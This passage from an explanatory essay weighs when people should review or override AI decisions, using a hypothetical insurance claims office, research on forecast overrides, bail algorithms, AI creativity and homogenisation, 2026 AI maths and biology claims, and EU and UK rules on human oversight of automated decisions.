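A field experiment at a car-parts retailer avoids some of these problems of interpretation. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, tested how letting merchants override a data-driven decision tool affected profits. Overall, the overrides reduced profitability, by 5.77% according to the published version. But the merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, and worse on mature and declining ones. A plausible explanation is that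 a growing product has a short and unrepresentative sales history, which gives a tool that learns from past sales less useful data.

Human adjustments to sales forecasts also have mixed results. Fildes and Goodwin examined more than 60,000 forecasts at four companies based in Britain, which on average adjusted 75% of the forecasts their software produced. At the three companies that weren't retailers, adjustments reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points. Small adjustments mostly wasted time, but large ones tended to help, probably because forecasters need a good reason to risk them.

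Downward adjustments helped much more than upward ones, over a third of which went in the wrong direction. If the three companies had banned upward adjustments and kept the rest, the improvement would have been over 20 points. Companies wouldn't want a permanent ban, since promotions do raise sales, but the comparison shows how much the bad overrides reduced the benefit of the good ones.

A larger analysis is less favourable to the forecasters. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. There was only weak evidence that forecasters made good use of information the software lacked, and they often seemed to respond to irrelevant cues.

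The findings of these studies are fairly consistent, but the systems they tested are old or simple. The bail tool adds up points, the hiring test dates from before 2015, and the forecasts in the 2007 study came from ordinary statistical software. None of these systems could read a letter or a case file. Current models can, so staff should have fewer facts that the system lacks and fewer good reasons to override it. But a language model can fail on easy cases in ways that a points system doesn't, which would give people more obvious errors to catch. The 2026 experiments with current models don't settle this, because the raters were lay people with little private information about the questions. An office should therefore expect most staff overrides to do harm until its own records show otherwise, and should have staff record the reason for each override.

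### Goals that someone has to choose

An analysis can estimate how likely a claim is to be valid, but not how bad it is to refuse a valid one. In the invented claims office, the director has decided that refusing a valid claim is three times as bad as paying an invalid one. Suppose the AI gives a claim a 30% chance of being valid. If both errors were equally bad, the office should refuse it. With the director's weights and the same estimate, the office should pay, because refusing has an expected harm of 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 and paying has an expected harm of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. In general, it should pay whenever the chance that the claim is valid exceeds 25%.

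Such choices call for a person to set the goal, but not for a person on every case. A handler who finds the office too strict and quietly pays more claims changes the policy only for the customers who happen to reach that handler. The handler should instead raise the disagreement with the director, who can change the weights for everyone.

An appeal to values can also conceal a mistake about facts, which the method from the bail study helps detect. If a handler pays 80% of claims and the AI pays 75%, the office can set the AI to pay 80% and compare their errors. A handler who misjudges which claims are valid will do worse than the AI at that rate, but one who is merely more generous will do as well.

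Sometimes nobody has noticed that the goal is unsettled. At the retailer that Fildes and Goodwin studied, upward adjustments raised the average error from 32% to 65%. The forecasters often wanted a figure that sales would rarely exceed, rather than the most likely one, so that the shops wouldn't run out of stock. But they called this figure a forecast and had never agreed how much risk of running out was acceptable. Scoring them against actual sales was unfair, as any test of an AI against people pursuing a different goal would be.

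### When no correct answer exists

Some tasks in a claims office look like analysis, but nobody has an answer to score them against. Examples include deciding whether a customer took "reasonable care" of a bicycle and how much to offer for the distress of a long delay. Nobody can show that the AI is more accurate on these tasks, so the main argument for deferring to it doesn't apply. Judgments of taste and originality in creative work have the same problem.

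That is a reason for people to set the goal by deciding what "reasonable care" means, and to audit samples for decisions they find indefensible. It is a weaker reason for having handlers decide each case, because nobody can show that the handlers are accurate either. The office can, however, measure whether they agree. If two experienced handlers independently disagree on a third of the same cases, a customer's result depends largely on who opened the file. An AI that applies a written rule to everyone would treat similar customers more alike, though it might treat them all badly if the rule is bad.

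People can also easily mistake an answer that is expensive to get for one that can't be found. The office may not know whether a storm or years of neglect made a roof leak, but a surveyor could find out. If the office pays for surveys of a random sample of claims, it can score the AI and the handlers, and the task becomes ordinary analysis.

### Unfamiliar cases and people who cheat

The claims AI's 94% accuracy is an average over the claims on which the office tested it. If the test included no boats, the office can infer very little from that average about the AI's accuracy on a vintage boat. The office brings in a specialist because that accuracy is unknown and the specialist can ring a boatyard.

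People do not always handle unfamiliar problems better than AI. Margondai and colleagues list novel problems among the areas where humans keep an advantage. One of their main examples is ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which 62% of recorded human attempts succeeded, while leading AI systems scored under 5% at its release in 2025. Newer systems have since scored much higher. The car-parts experiment is better evidence for office work, because the people in it had relevant experience and the tool had little past data to learn from.

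If an office may receive claims unlike those its test covered, it needs people to handle the exceptions and someone to monitor outcomes, since a new kind of storm or a change in building rules can make a whole stream of claims unfamiliar at once. Unfamiliarity doesn't justify putting a person in charge if that person is equally unfamiliar with the claim and has only the same file as the system. Nor does it if handlers can declare any claim exceptional, because they would go back to overriding the system for exceptions that aren't real. The office should define unusual claims in advance as those its test didn't cover.

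Past accuracy is also an unreliable guide when people try to deceive the AI. The office measured the AI on customers who were mostly not trying to cheat. A customer who wants to cheat can look for whatever the AI lets through, and a forged invoice that works once may work a hundred times because the same AI reads every invoice.

However, people who only read the same invoices may do no better. In the experiments with fake hotel reviews, people did worse than the AI. An investigator is useful because they can obtain facts that the cheat doesn't control, for example by calling the garage that supposedly issued the invoice. Random audits also help, since nobody can learn how to avoid them.

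### Do high stakes favour the person?

Many people would say that a person must make any decision that could ruin somebody's life. Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025) defend a version of this view in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*. They sort tasks by risk and complexity, and let the AI work alone only where both are low. As the risk rises, people oversee more of the work or lead it themselves. They want strict human oversight of dispensing medication, which is simple but dangerous. They accept that an AI may do better on average, but argue that people can help prevent rare errors with grave consequences.

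The opposing view is that accuracy matters most when the stakes are high. If every error becomes ten times as harmful, so do the extra errors that staff would make, so raising the stakes equally for all errors doesn't change whether the staff or the AI system does better. Bail is a high-stakes decision, and Angelova and colleagues conclude that automating release decisions could substantially reduce misconduct in the city they studied.

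The dispute turns on whether grave errors are distributed in the same way as ordinary ones. Suppose that 5 of the AI's 600 errors are grave, such as refusing emergency housing to a family whose home has burnt down, while the staff would make only 1 such error among their 1,200. If a grave error is k times as bad as an ordinary one, the two parties' monthly costs are:

- AI = 595 + 5k
- Staff = 1,199 + k

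The two are equal when k = 151. If a grave error is worse than 151 ordinary ones, the office should prefer the staff, even though they make twice as many errors. So Afroogh and colleagues could be right about a particular task, but showing this requires counting the grave errors made by both the staff and the AI.

The count of grave errors also has to include those made when a person oversees the AI, as Afroogh and colleagues recommend. A reviewer who sees the AI's answer may miss a grave error that they would have avoided alone. Afroogh and colleagues cite findings that faulty AI can mislead clinicians at every level of expertise, including specialists. They treat this as a reason to involve people, but I think it weakens the case for a reviewer, since a misled specialist won't catch the error.

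Grave errors are also hard to count because they are rare. If the AI makes 5 grave errors in 10,000 claims, an audit of 1,000 claims will find 0.5 on average. Until the office has collected enough cases, it is reasonable to have a person approve the few kinds of decision that could go gravely wrong. Often the office can instead make an irreversible error recoverable, without giving up the AI's accuracy elsewhere. For example, it could pay for emergency housing first and check the claim later.

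Failures that spread quickly also call for automatic limits and someone with the power to stop the system. *Believing in Analytics*, by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, describes how automatic pricing once produced a $23 million textbook and, on another occasion, offered thousands of products at £0.01, which cost many small sellers up to £100,000. Almost anyone would have noticed these prices, but a rule that blocks any price far outside the usual range would also have caught them, so a person doesn't need to approve every price.

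Severity is not a clear guide when both possible errors are severe. A harmless defendant who is detained can lose their job, and a dangerous one who is released can do much greater harm to somebody else. A rule that a person may always choose the "safe" option doesn't help in such cases, because neither option is safe.

### Answering for a decision

When the office refuses a claim, the customer may reasonably want someone to explain the refusal, listen to an objection and correct a mistake. An AI can write the explanation, but the office needs a person with the authority to change the outcome and to accept blame for it. For some decisions, the law requires a person anyway.

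Making people answerable changes their decisions, though not necessarily for the better. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that bail judges facing competitive elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before an election. The judges returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct rates barely changed. In a separate natural experiment, Albright found that recommendations of leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. This fits the idea that judges felt less exposed to blame for a mistake if the algorithm had recommended the same decision.

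So answerability is a poor way to make decisions more accurate. It matters because the people affected are owed an answer, which requires someone to handle their objections and a manager to answer for the system as a whole. A signature on every letter is unnecessary, since a customer gains nothing from a named person who can't change the decision.

Some customers will also want to deal with a person for its own sake. Afroogh and colleagues note that patients often value the human touch and emotional support of doctors and nurses, even when an AI could diagnose as well or better. The office can usually respect this preference by having a person deliver and discuss the AI's decision.

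### The test applied to claims handling

"Claims handling" is too broad a task for the six questions because the answers differ across its parts. The invented office can split the work into six tasks. The numbers in the second column refer to the questions at the start of this section.

| Task | Questions answered yes | Who decides | Main roles for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting policy, such as how bad a wrongful refusal is | 2, 3, 6 | A person | Setting the goal |
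| Choosing the data the AI may use | 2, 6, sometimes 1 | A person, after the AI has tested what each kind of data adds | Setting the goal, auditing samples of the records |
| Scoring ordinary claims as valid or invalid | Usually none | The AI | Auditing samples, monitoring outcomes, holding the power to stop the system |
| Unusual claims | 4, often 1 | A specialist | Handling exceptions |
| Fraud | 4, 5, 6, and 1 after an investigation | The AI picks out suspicious claims, and a person decides whether to accuse the customer | Approving single outputs, auditing samples |
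| Appeals | 6, often 1 | A person who can change the outcome | Handling exceptions |

A single clear yes can justify a role for a person, while three doubtful ones may not.

Choosing data is only partly a technical task. The AI can measure how much a customer's postcode improves its accuracy, but whether the office should treat customers differently because of where they live is a question of values. Staff may also know things the records don't show, such as that one branch used to mark every unfinished claim as refused.

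The case for a human reviewer is weakest in scoring, although the office will find it hardest to remove people there because scoring is most of what the staff used to do. The AI makes half as many errors, the office eventually learns the right answers, and most handlers have only the information the AI has. A handler who learns something by telephone can add it to the file. Question 5 applies to a few of these claims, such as those for emergency housing, which the office can treat separately.

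Fraud is the only task in the table where a person approves individual outputs as a rule. A false accusation can harm a customer for years. The usual objection to this role is much weaker here because the investigator has normally gathered facts that the AI lacked, but it applies again if the investigator has no time to investigate and only rereads the file.

Appeals carry the same risk. A customer who appeals often supplies something new that the handler can use, such as a photograph or a repair bill. If the customer supplies nothing new, the handler is again judging evidence that a more accurate system has already judged. The office should then give the handler the time and budget to gather new evidence, for example by sending a surveyor, before asking them to confirm or overturn the refusal.

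## The limits of AI in creative work and where people help

The invented claims office also does some creative work. It writes a customer leaflet before each storm season and occasionally needs a new way to detect forged invoices. The office can test a new detection method by running it on old invoices and counting the forgeries it catches, but it has no such test for the leaflet. Like a new detection method, a proof, molecule or computer program takes invention to find, but a test can then show whether it works. People judge fiction, design and most advertising by taste, even if an advertiser can count sales later.

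Claims about AI creativity also tend to mix up quality, originality and variety. Quality is how good a single piece is, and originality is how far it departs from what already existed. Variety is how much the pieces in a set differ from one another. If the office's twelve branches each ask an AI for a leaflet, the leaflets may all be well written but show the same umbrella.

### How training can narrow variety

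Developers first train a language model to predict text, which exposes it to many ways of answering the same request. They then train it towards answers that people prefer. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the language model to produce answers with a high predicted reward. In the textbook version, the share of each answer changes in proportion to its reward's exponential:

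new share ∝ old share × e^(r/β)

When a model is trained on raters' preferences, a mild majority preference can push out nearly everything else. Suppose a model uses ten metaphors for time equally often, and raters prefer one of them to each of the others 60% of the time. The usual formula converts this preference into a reward lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The effect of that lead depends on β, which sets how closely the model has to stay to its earlier behaviour. If β is 0.1, the preferred metaphor becomes 58 times as common as each of the others, and its share rises from 10% to 86%. Real training is messier than this, and a larger β would preserve more variety.

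In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found signs that current systems apply a single standard of quality. They had 25 people judge each answer or pair of answers, and scores from reward models and language models matched the human ratings less well where those people disagreed. This doesn't prove that training on preferences makes answers alike. Models from different companies also resemble each other, and Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and training on AI-written text as possible reasons.

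### How researchers measure it

To measure variety, researchers usually convert each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then compare two lists, a and b, by the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Jiang and colleagues studied more than 70 models, 25 of them in detail, and collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. They scored the similarity of the answers on a scale where identical texts score 1 and unrelated texts score close to 0. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models was 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

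These numbers are less alarming than they look. Jiang and colleagues compared them with random pairs of answers, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but those pairs mostly answered different requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and a format. In their sample, pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Shared topic and format don't explain all of the convergence, since the same-request pairs in the original paper exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. The current text of the original paper describes the random pairs as only a reference for the scale.

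Counts of ideas are easier to interpret. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each of 750 answers compared time to, and 80.5% of them used a river. The figure was 90.2% for answers from the original paper's models. But the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and neither team measured how often people would choose it. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small comparison with people recruited online, then dropped it because they suspected that most submissions came from AI.

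### Stories that were better singly and more alike together

Experiments on people who use AI do compare them with people who work without it. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group wrote without AI, another could request one three-sentence starting idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. Six hundred evaluators each rated six stories without knowing which writers had been offered AI.

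The evaluators rated stories from the five-idea group 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness, meaning how well the story suited its audience and how likely it was to become a published book. With one idea, the gains were 5.4% and 3.7%. Before writing, the writers took a short creativity test in which they listed ten words as different from each other as possible. People with low scores gained most from the AI's ideas, while those with the highest scores gained little.

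Doshi and Hauser also measured how similar each story was to the average of the others in its group, on a scale up to 100. Access to one AI idea raised this similarity by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. The unassisted stories' scores spanned 8.1 points from the least typical story to the most typical, so these increases amount to 9% to 11% of that range. Assisted stories were also about 5% more similar to the AI's suggestion than unassisted stories were to a random AI idea on the same topic.

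Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains from using the AI but readers get a narrower choice of stories. Their experiment included no stories by GPT-4 alone, so it can't show whether the writers improved on what the AI would have written by itself.

Other experiments mostly find effects in the same direction, but the sizes vary. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 28 studies with 8,214 participants. AI alone and people alone were about equally creative (effect size −0.05, not significant). People with AI did better than people without it (+0.27), but their ideas were much less diverse (−0.86). *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) pooled 19 studies of sameness and found a smaller effect, reported as 0.33 in a conference version, *Generative AI makes creative output more homogeneous*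 (2026). If the scores follow a bell curve, a random piece made with AI would be more typical of its group than one made without AI about 59% of the time with an effect of 0.33, and about 73% of the time with an effect of 0.86.

Sameness was stronger in tasks that restricted what the ideas could be about, which is bad news for a leaflet about storms.

The finding that AI and people are equally creative is probably out of date, because many of the pooled studies used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. It also depends on which people the AI is compared with. According to a 2026 review, *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, language models do best in loosely controlled comparisons with people and lose to the best human answers.

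### AI against trained writers

Comparison with skilled professionals is a harder test, which AI both failed and passed in one study. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared three AI models with writers who had master's-level training in creative writing. Each had to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors. Then 28 readers with the same training and 516 college-educated general readers chose between human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which.

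When the models had only instructions and examples, the trained readers strongly preferred the human excerpts. The general readers preferred the AI's writing quality and had no clear preference on style. The researchers then tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of individual authors, for 30 of the 50. After that, both groups preferred the AI:

| Estimated chance of choosing the tuned AI's excerpt | Trained readers | General readers |
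|---|---|---|
| Closer to the author's style | 74% | 80% |
| Better written | 58% | 70% |

Tuning a model and generating enough text for a novel cost a median of $81 per author, not counting the human work of turning that text into a readable book. An AI detector identified 97% of the excerpts from untuned models as AI-written, but only 3% of those from tuned models.

The study is strong evidence against a fixed ceiling on the quality of AI prose, at least in short passages. A cheap round of extra training removed much of what the experts had objected to, such as clichés. The study is much weaker evidence about originality, because the task was to imitate an existing author and the researchers supplied detailed instructions about the content. Fine-tuning on published books without permission may be unlawful, and authors are suing several AI companies over training on their work.

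### Research ideas before and after testing

Experts first judge research ideas on paper, partly by taste, and experiments later show whether the ideas work. In an earlier study of ideas for research on language technology, experts rated an AI system's ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers then carried out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI's, assigned at random. They spent an average of 103 hours on each, and 58 experts reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives the average scores out of 10, before and after testing.

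| | Human ideas | AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 → 4.9 | 5.8 → 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 → 4.5 | 5.7 → 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 → 4.8 | 6.0 → 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 → 4.0 | 5.4 → 3.4 |

After testing, scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI's ideas also ended up scoring lower, but with only 43 ideas that difference could be due to chance. The study therefore shows that the AI's initial lead was misleading, but not that the human ideas were better. The AI system was based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now several generations old.

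### Proofs and an enzyme in 2026

Recent results in mathematics are strong evidence that AI can produce something new. The research organisation Epoch AI built a test from problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of these problems, chose 68 that he considered among the most difficult and interesting still open in August 2026. The AI had to write its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

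In the first results from Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems on a budget of $300 per problem, and four other models solved none. With more attempts and larger budgets, Astra solved five. All these attempts cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by somebody, many of them in a single release from OpenAI.

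OpenAI published that release on 6 October, with 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean. The rest depend on human checkers, who soon found problems. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error the day after the release and revised 14 others.

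Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Without them, outsiders can't tell which kinds of problem the model is good at.

After a proof passes Lean's check, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) notes. Lean also doesn't check whether somebody else had the idea first. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had found existing solutions that Bloom didn't know about, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts. OpenAI announced ten new results in August 2026, and experts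 told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used recent ideas from other mathematicians without properly citing them.

A similar dispute followed Anthropic's announcement in September 2026 that its model Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's biologists had told Claude to look for interesting examples of a certain kind of enzyme. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 AI agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them down to 20. One agent found a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme.

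Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his team had been studying the same system for four years and had shared its unpublished findings with Claude while using it for their work. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic replies that it didn't train Claude on user transcripts and knew of no published description of the system. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work.

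If Anthropic is right, Claude took less than a day to find something that a specialist team had thought worth years of study. The discovery was much less independent if Mestre's findings reached the model. Either way, the pattern in the DNA is real, but nobody has yet established what the system does.

### Will the limits last?

One reason to think so is that work judged by taste has no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs. Lean can confirm that a model's strange proof is correct, but when a model writes a strange story, the only training signal is that most raters disliked it. Training therefore pushes models towards what most people already like, and this push doesn't weaken as models become more capable. Millions of people also use the same few models, so they will get similar suggestions however good those suggestions are.

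The counterargument is that several of the measured weaknesses shrank when people tried to fix them. Extra training fixed the prose that experts disliked. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. The most common idea's share of the classifiable answers then fell from 48% to about 35%. However, the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and many more answers became impossible to classify.

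The limits on quality will probably keep shrinking, fastest where a test can show whether the model succeeded. Sameness is more likely to last, because a better model may give everyone the same better idea. But sameness depends partly on how people use AI, so users can reduce it without waiting for better models.

### Brief, first ideas, choice and editing

In creative work, people are most useful before the AI starts and after it has produced several candidates. They write the brief, write down their own ideas, choose among the candidates and edit the result. The evidence is much stronger for some of these steps than for others.

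**Writing the brief.** The brief says what the work is for and who it is for. The experiments with metaphors show that the wording of a request affects the output. But the rewordings were standard sentences that a company could add to every request automatically, so the experiments are better evidence for having a good brief than for having a person write it. AI may already be setting some of its own tasks. Several mathematicians doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions its model answered, and suspect that the model posed them itself. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked about this. The stronger reason for a person to write the brief is that somebody in the claims office has to decide whether the leaflet should reassure customers or get them to clear their gutters.

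People can write down a few ideas of their own before asking an AI for more. The writers in Doshi and Hauser's experiment stayed close to the AI's suggestion once they had seen it. A person who starts alone has at least some ideas that the AI did not influence. This is an inference, since the experiment didn't test that order. Keeping the AI's ideas from people altogether would be a mistake, because the less creative writers gained the most from them.

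**Choosing among candidates.** AI makes candidates cheap, but choosing from them only helps if the person can tell which are good. If ratings and true quality both follow a bell curve, the expected gain from picking the top-rated candidate is:

gain = r × m

Here r is the correlation between the person's ratings and true quality, and m is how far the best of n candidates lies above the average, in standard deviations. For ten candidates m is about 1.54, and for a hundred it is about 2.51. A poor judge with r = 0.2 gains 0.31 standard deviations from ten candidates and 0.50 from a hundred, while a judge with r = 0.4 gains 0.62 from ten. In this example, doubling r improves the result more than having ten times as many candidates.

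The candidates also have to differ from one another. In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, 85% of the answers that gave a single metaphor for time used a river. Someone who draws ten of these answers at random has about a one in five chance of getting only rivers.

**Editing.** This step has the least direct evidence, because none of these experiments compared AI drafts before and after a person edited them. Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis found that human-AI combinations did better at creating content than at making decisions, but it didn't isolate editing. The need for editing is easier to show. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague found one of OpenAI's papers so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. An editor at the claims office should also check that the policy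 covers everything the leaflet promises.

### When people choose badly

Si and colleagues' study gives reason not to trust expert choice too much. Experts' ratings of ideas on paper mostly correlated only weakly with the ideas' scores after testing. For the AI's ideas, experts' excitement correlated moderately negatively with those scores, so a laboratory that funded the AI ideas its experts found most exciting might have done better by choosing at random. Where ideas are easy to test, testing should replace part of the judging. The claims office can try ten methods of detecting forgeries on last year's invoices before anyone judges which is most promising.

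Where no test exists, the choice of judges matters a lot. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, trained and general readers disagreed about the quality of the untuned AI's writing, so an advertiser who asks only professional writers may reject what customers would like. General readers also hardly agreed with each other. Their agreement on quality was 0.08, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. One colleague's favourite is therefore weak evidence of what customers would like, and the advertiser should ask a larger group of them.

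Authors may also be poor judges of their own work. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, outside evaluators thought AI ideas improved the stories, but writers with access to those ideas rated their own stories no higher than writers without access rated theirs. Handing the choice to another AI is also a problem because AI-written reviews of papers pay too much attention to technical validity and too little to novelty compared with expert reviews, according to research cited in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026).

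### Sameness across a portfolio

Even a good judge will miss repetition when looking at one piece at a time. Suppose each of the office's twelve branches picks the best leaflet from its own candidates, and nine of the twelve chosen leaflets show an umbrella. Each branch manager has made a reasonable choice, and only someone who compares all twelve will notice the repetition.

That person can also put a number on it. The effective number of ideas, which Schaeffer and colleagues use for metaphors, is the number of equally common ideas that would give the same spread:

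effective number = e^H, where H = −Σ p × ln p

Here p is the share of each idea. If the other three leaflets each use a different idea, one idea has a share of 9/12 and three have 1/12 each, so the effective number is about 2.3. If last year's staff had used six ideas twice each, their effective number would have been 6. Last year's leaflets are a fair comparison because people wrote them for the same purpose. The research on metaphors lacks this kind of baseline.

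How much variety the office needs depends on how people will use the leaflets. Most customers see only their own branch's leaflet, so they lose little if all twelve are alike, and the office could print the best one everywhere. Variety matters much more in research. If ten projects each have a 10% chance of success and fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. If all ten depend on the same idea and succeed or fail together, that chance is only 10%. A research supervisor should therefore read the proposals together before funding any, and give the teams different starting points if too many rely on the same idea.

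## Decisions in which the law requires a person

The claims office can use its accuracy figures to decide who scores ordinary claims, but it must still involve a person where the law requires one. In a few cases, the law forbids anyone to act until a person has confirmed the machine's answer. More often, it requires that somebody be able to step in, or gives the people affected a right to have a person review their case. If the office mistakes these requirements for a duty to sign every decision, it will give its staff the job they do worst.

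### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies its main human oversight duties only to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including hiring, promotion, dismissal, public benefits and credit scoring.

A system can be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. For example, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) count a tool as high-risk if it flags benefit applications as possible fraud and passes them to a case handler, because the flag determines who faces delay and further scrutiny. A chatbot that answers the handler's legal questions about a particular applicant is also high-risk. One that only looks up facts, such as the applicant's age, is exempt if the handler reviews its output.

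The act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must enable the people who oversee the system to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it enough
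- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it in a particular case, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires people to approve each output only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a street camera to a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

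The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people when it uses the system to make or help make decisions about them. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the authorities and suspend use.

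Article 26 lets deployers decide how to organise their staff for this. A bank could therefore argue that it meets the duty better with a few trained auditors who have the power to stop the system than with hundreds of clerks who sign its decisions. That reading is plausible but untested. The European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, requires the Commission to issue guidelines on both articles, and these may require more.

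The weakest of these duties concerns automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier) describes an uneven split of responsibility between providers and deployers. The provider has to enable awareness of the bias, but the deployer decides how many cases a reviewer gets and how fast they must work. A reviewer with 400 letters to sign in a day may know about automation bias but have no time to counter it.

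The Omnibus also postponed most of these duties. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the rules for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products covered by their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly. According to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

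One duty that already applies became weaker. Organisations that use AI must support their staff in learning about it, but they no longer have to ensure that staff know enough.

### When a score already counts as the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and covers many more decisions. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

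An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

Under 2018 guidelines from European data protection authorities, a decision can still be "solely" automated even if somebody signs it. For a reviewer to count, they must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

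The Court of Justice of the EU considered another way of avoiding the requirement for a human decision in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked the agency about her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that its customers made the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused the loan almost every time the score was poor. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency would not have to explain the score, and the lender, which did have to explain its decision, would not know how the score was calculated.

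The judgment does not set a percentage above which a lender counts as drawing "strongly" on a score, but an office can measure how much its reviewers depend on the AI. In the hypothetical claims office, staff who judge alone disagree with the AI on 14% of claims. If they disagree on only 1% when they see its answer first, the AI is in practice making most of the decisions.

The office would do better to admit that the decision is automated and meet the conditions for automated decisions than to encourage more overrides. Its staff are right in only 29% of their disagreements with the AI.

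The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it easier to automate significant decisions. Organisations may now generally do so, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. A decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. To judge this, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision by profiling, which is the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. The act doesn't set a minimum review time or an error rate for the person involved, though ministers can add detail through regulations.

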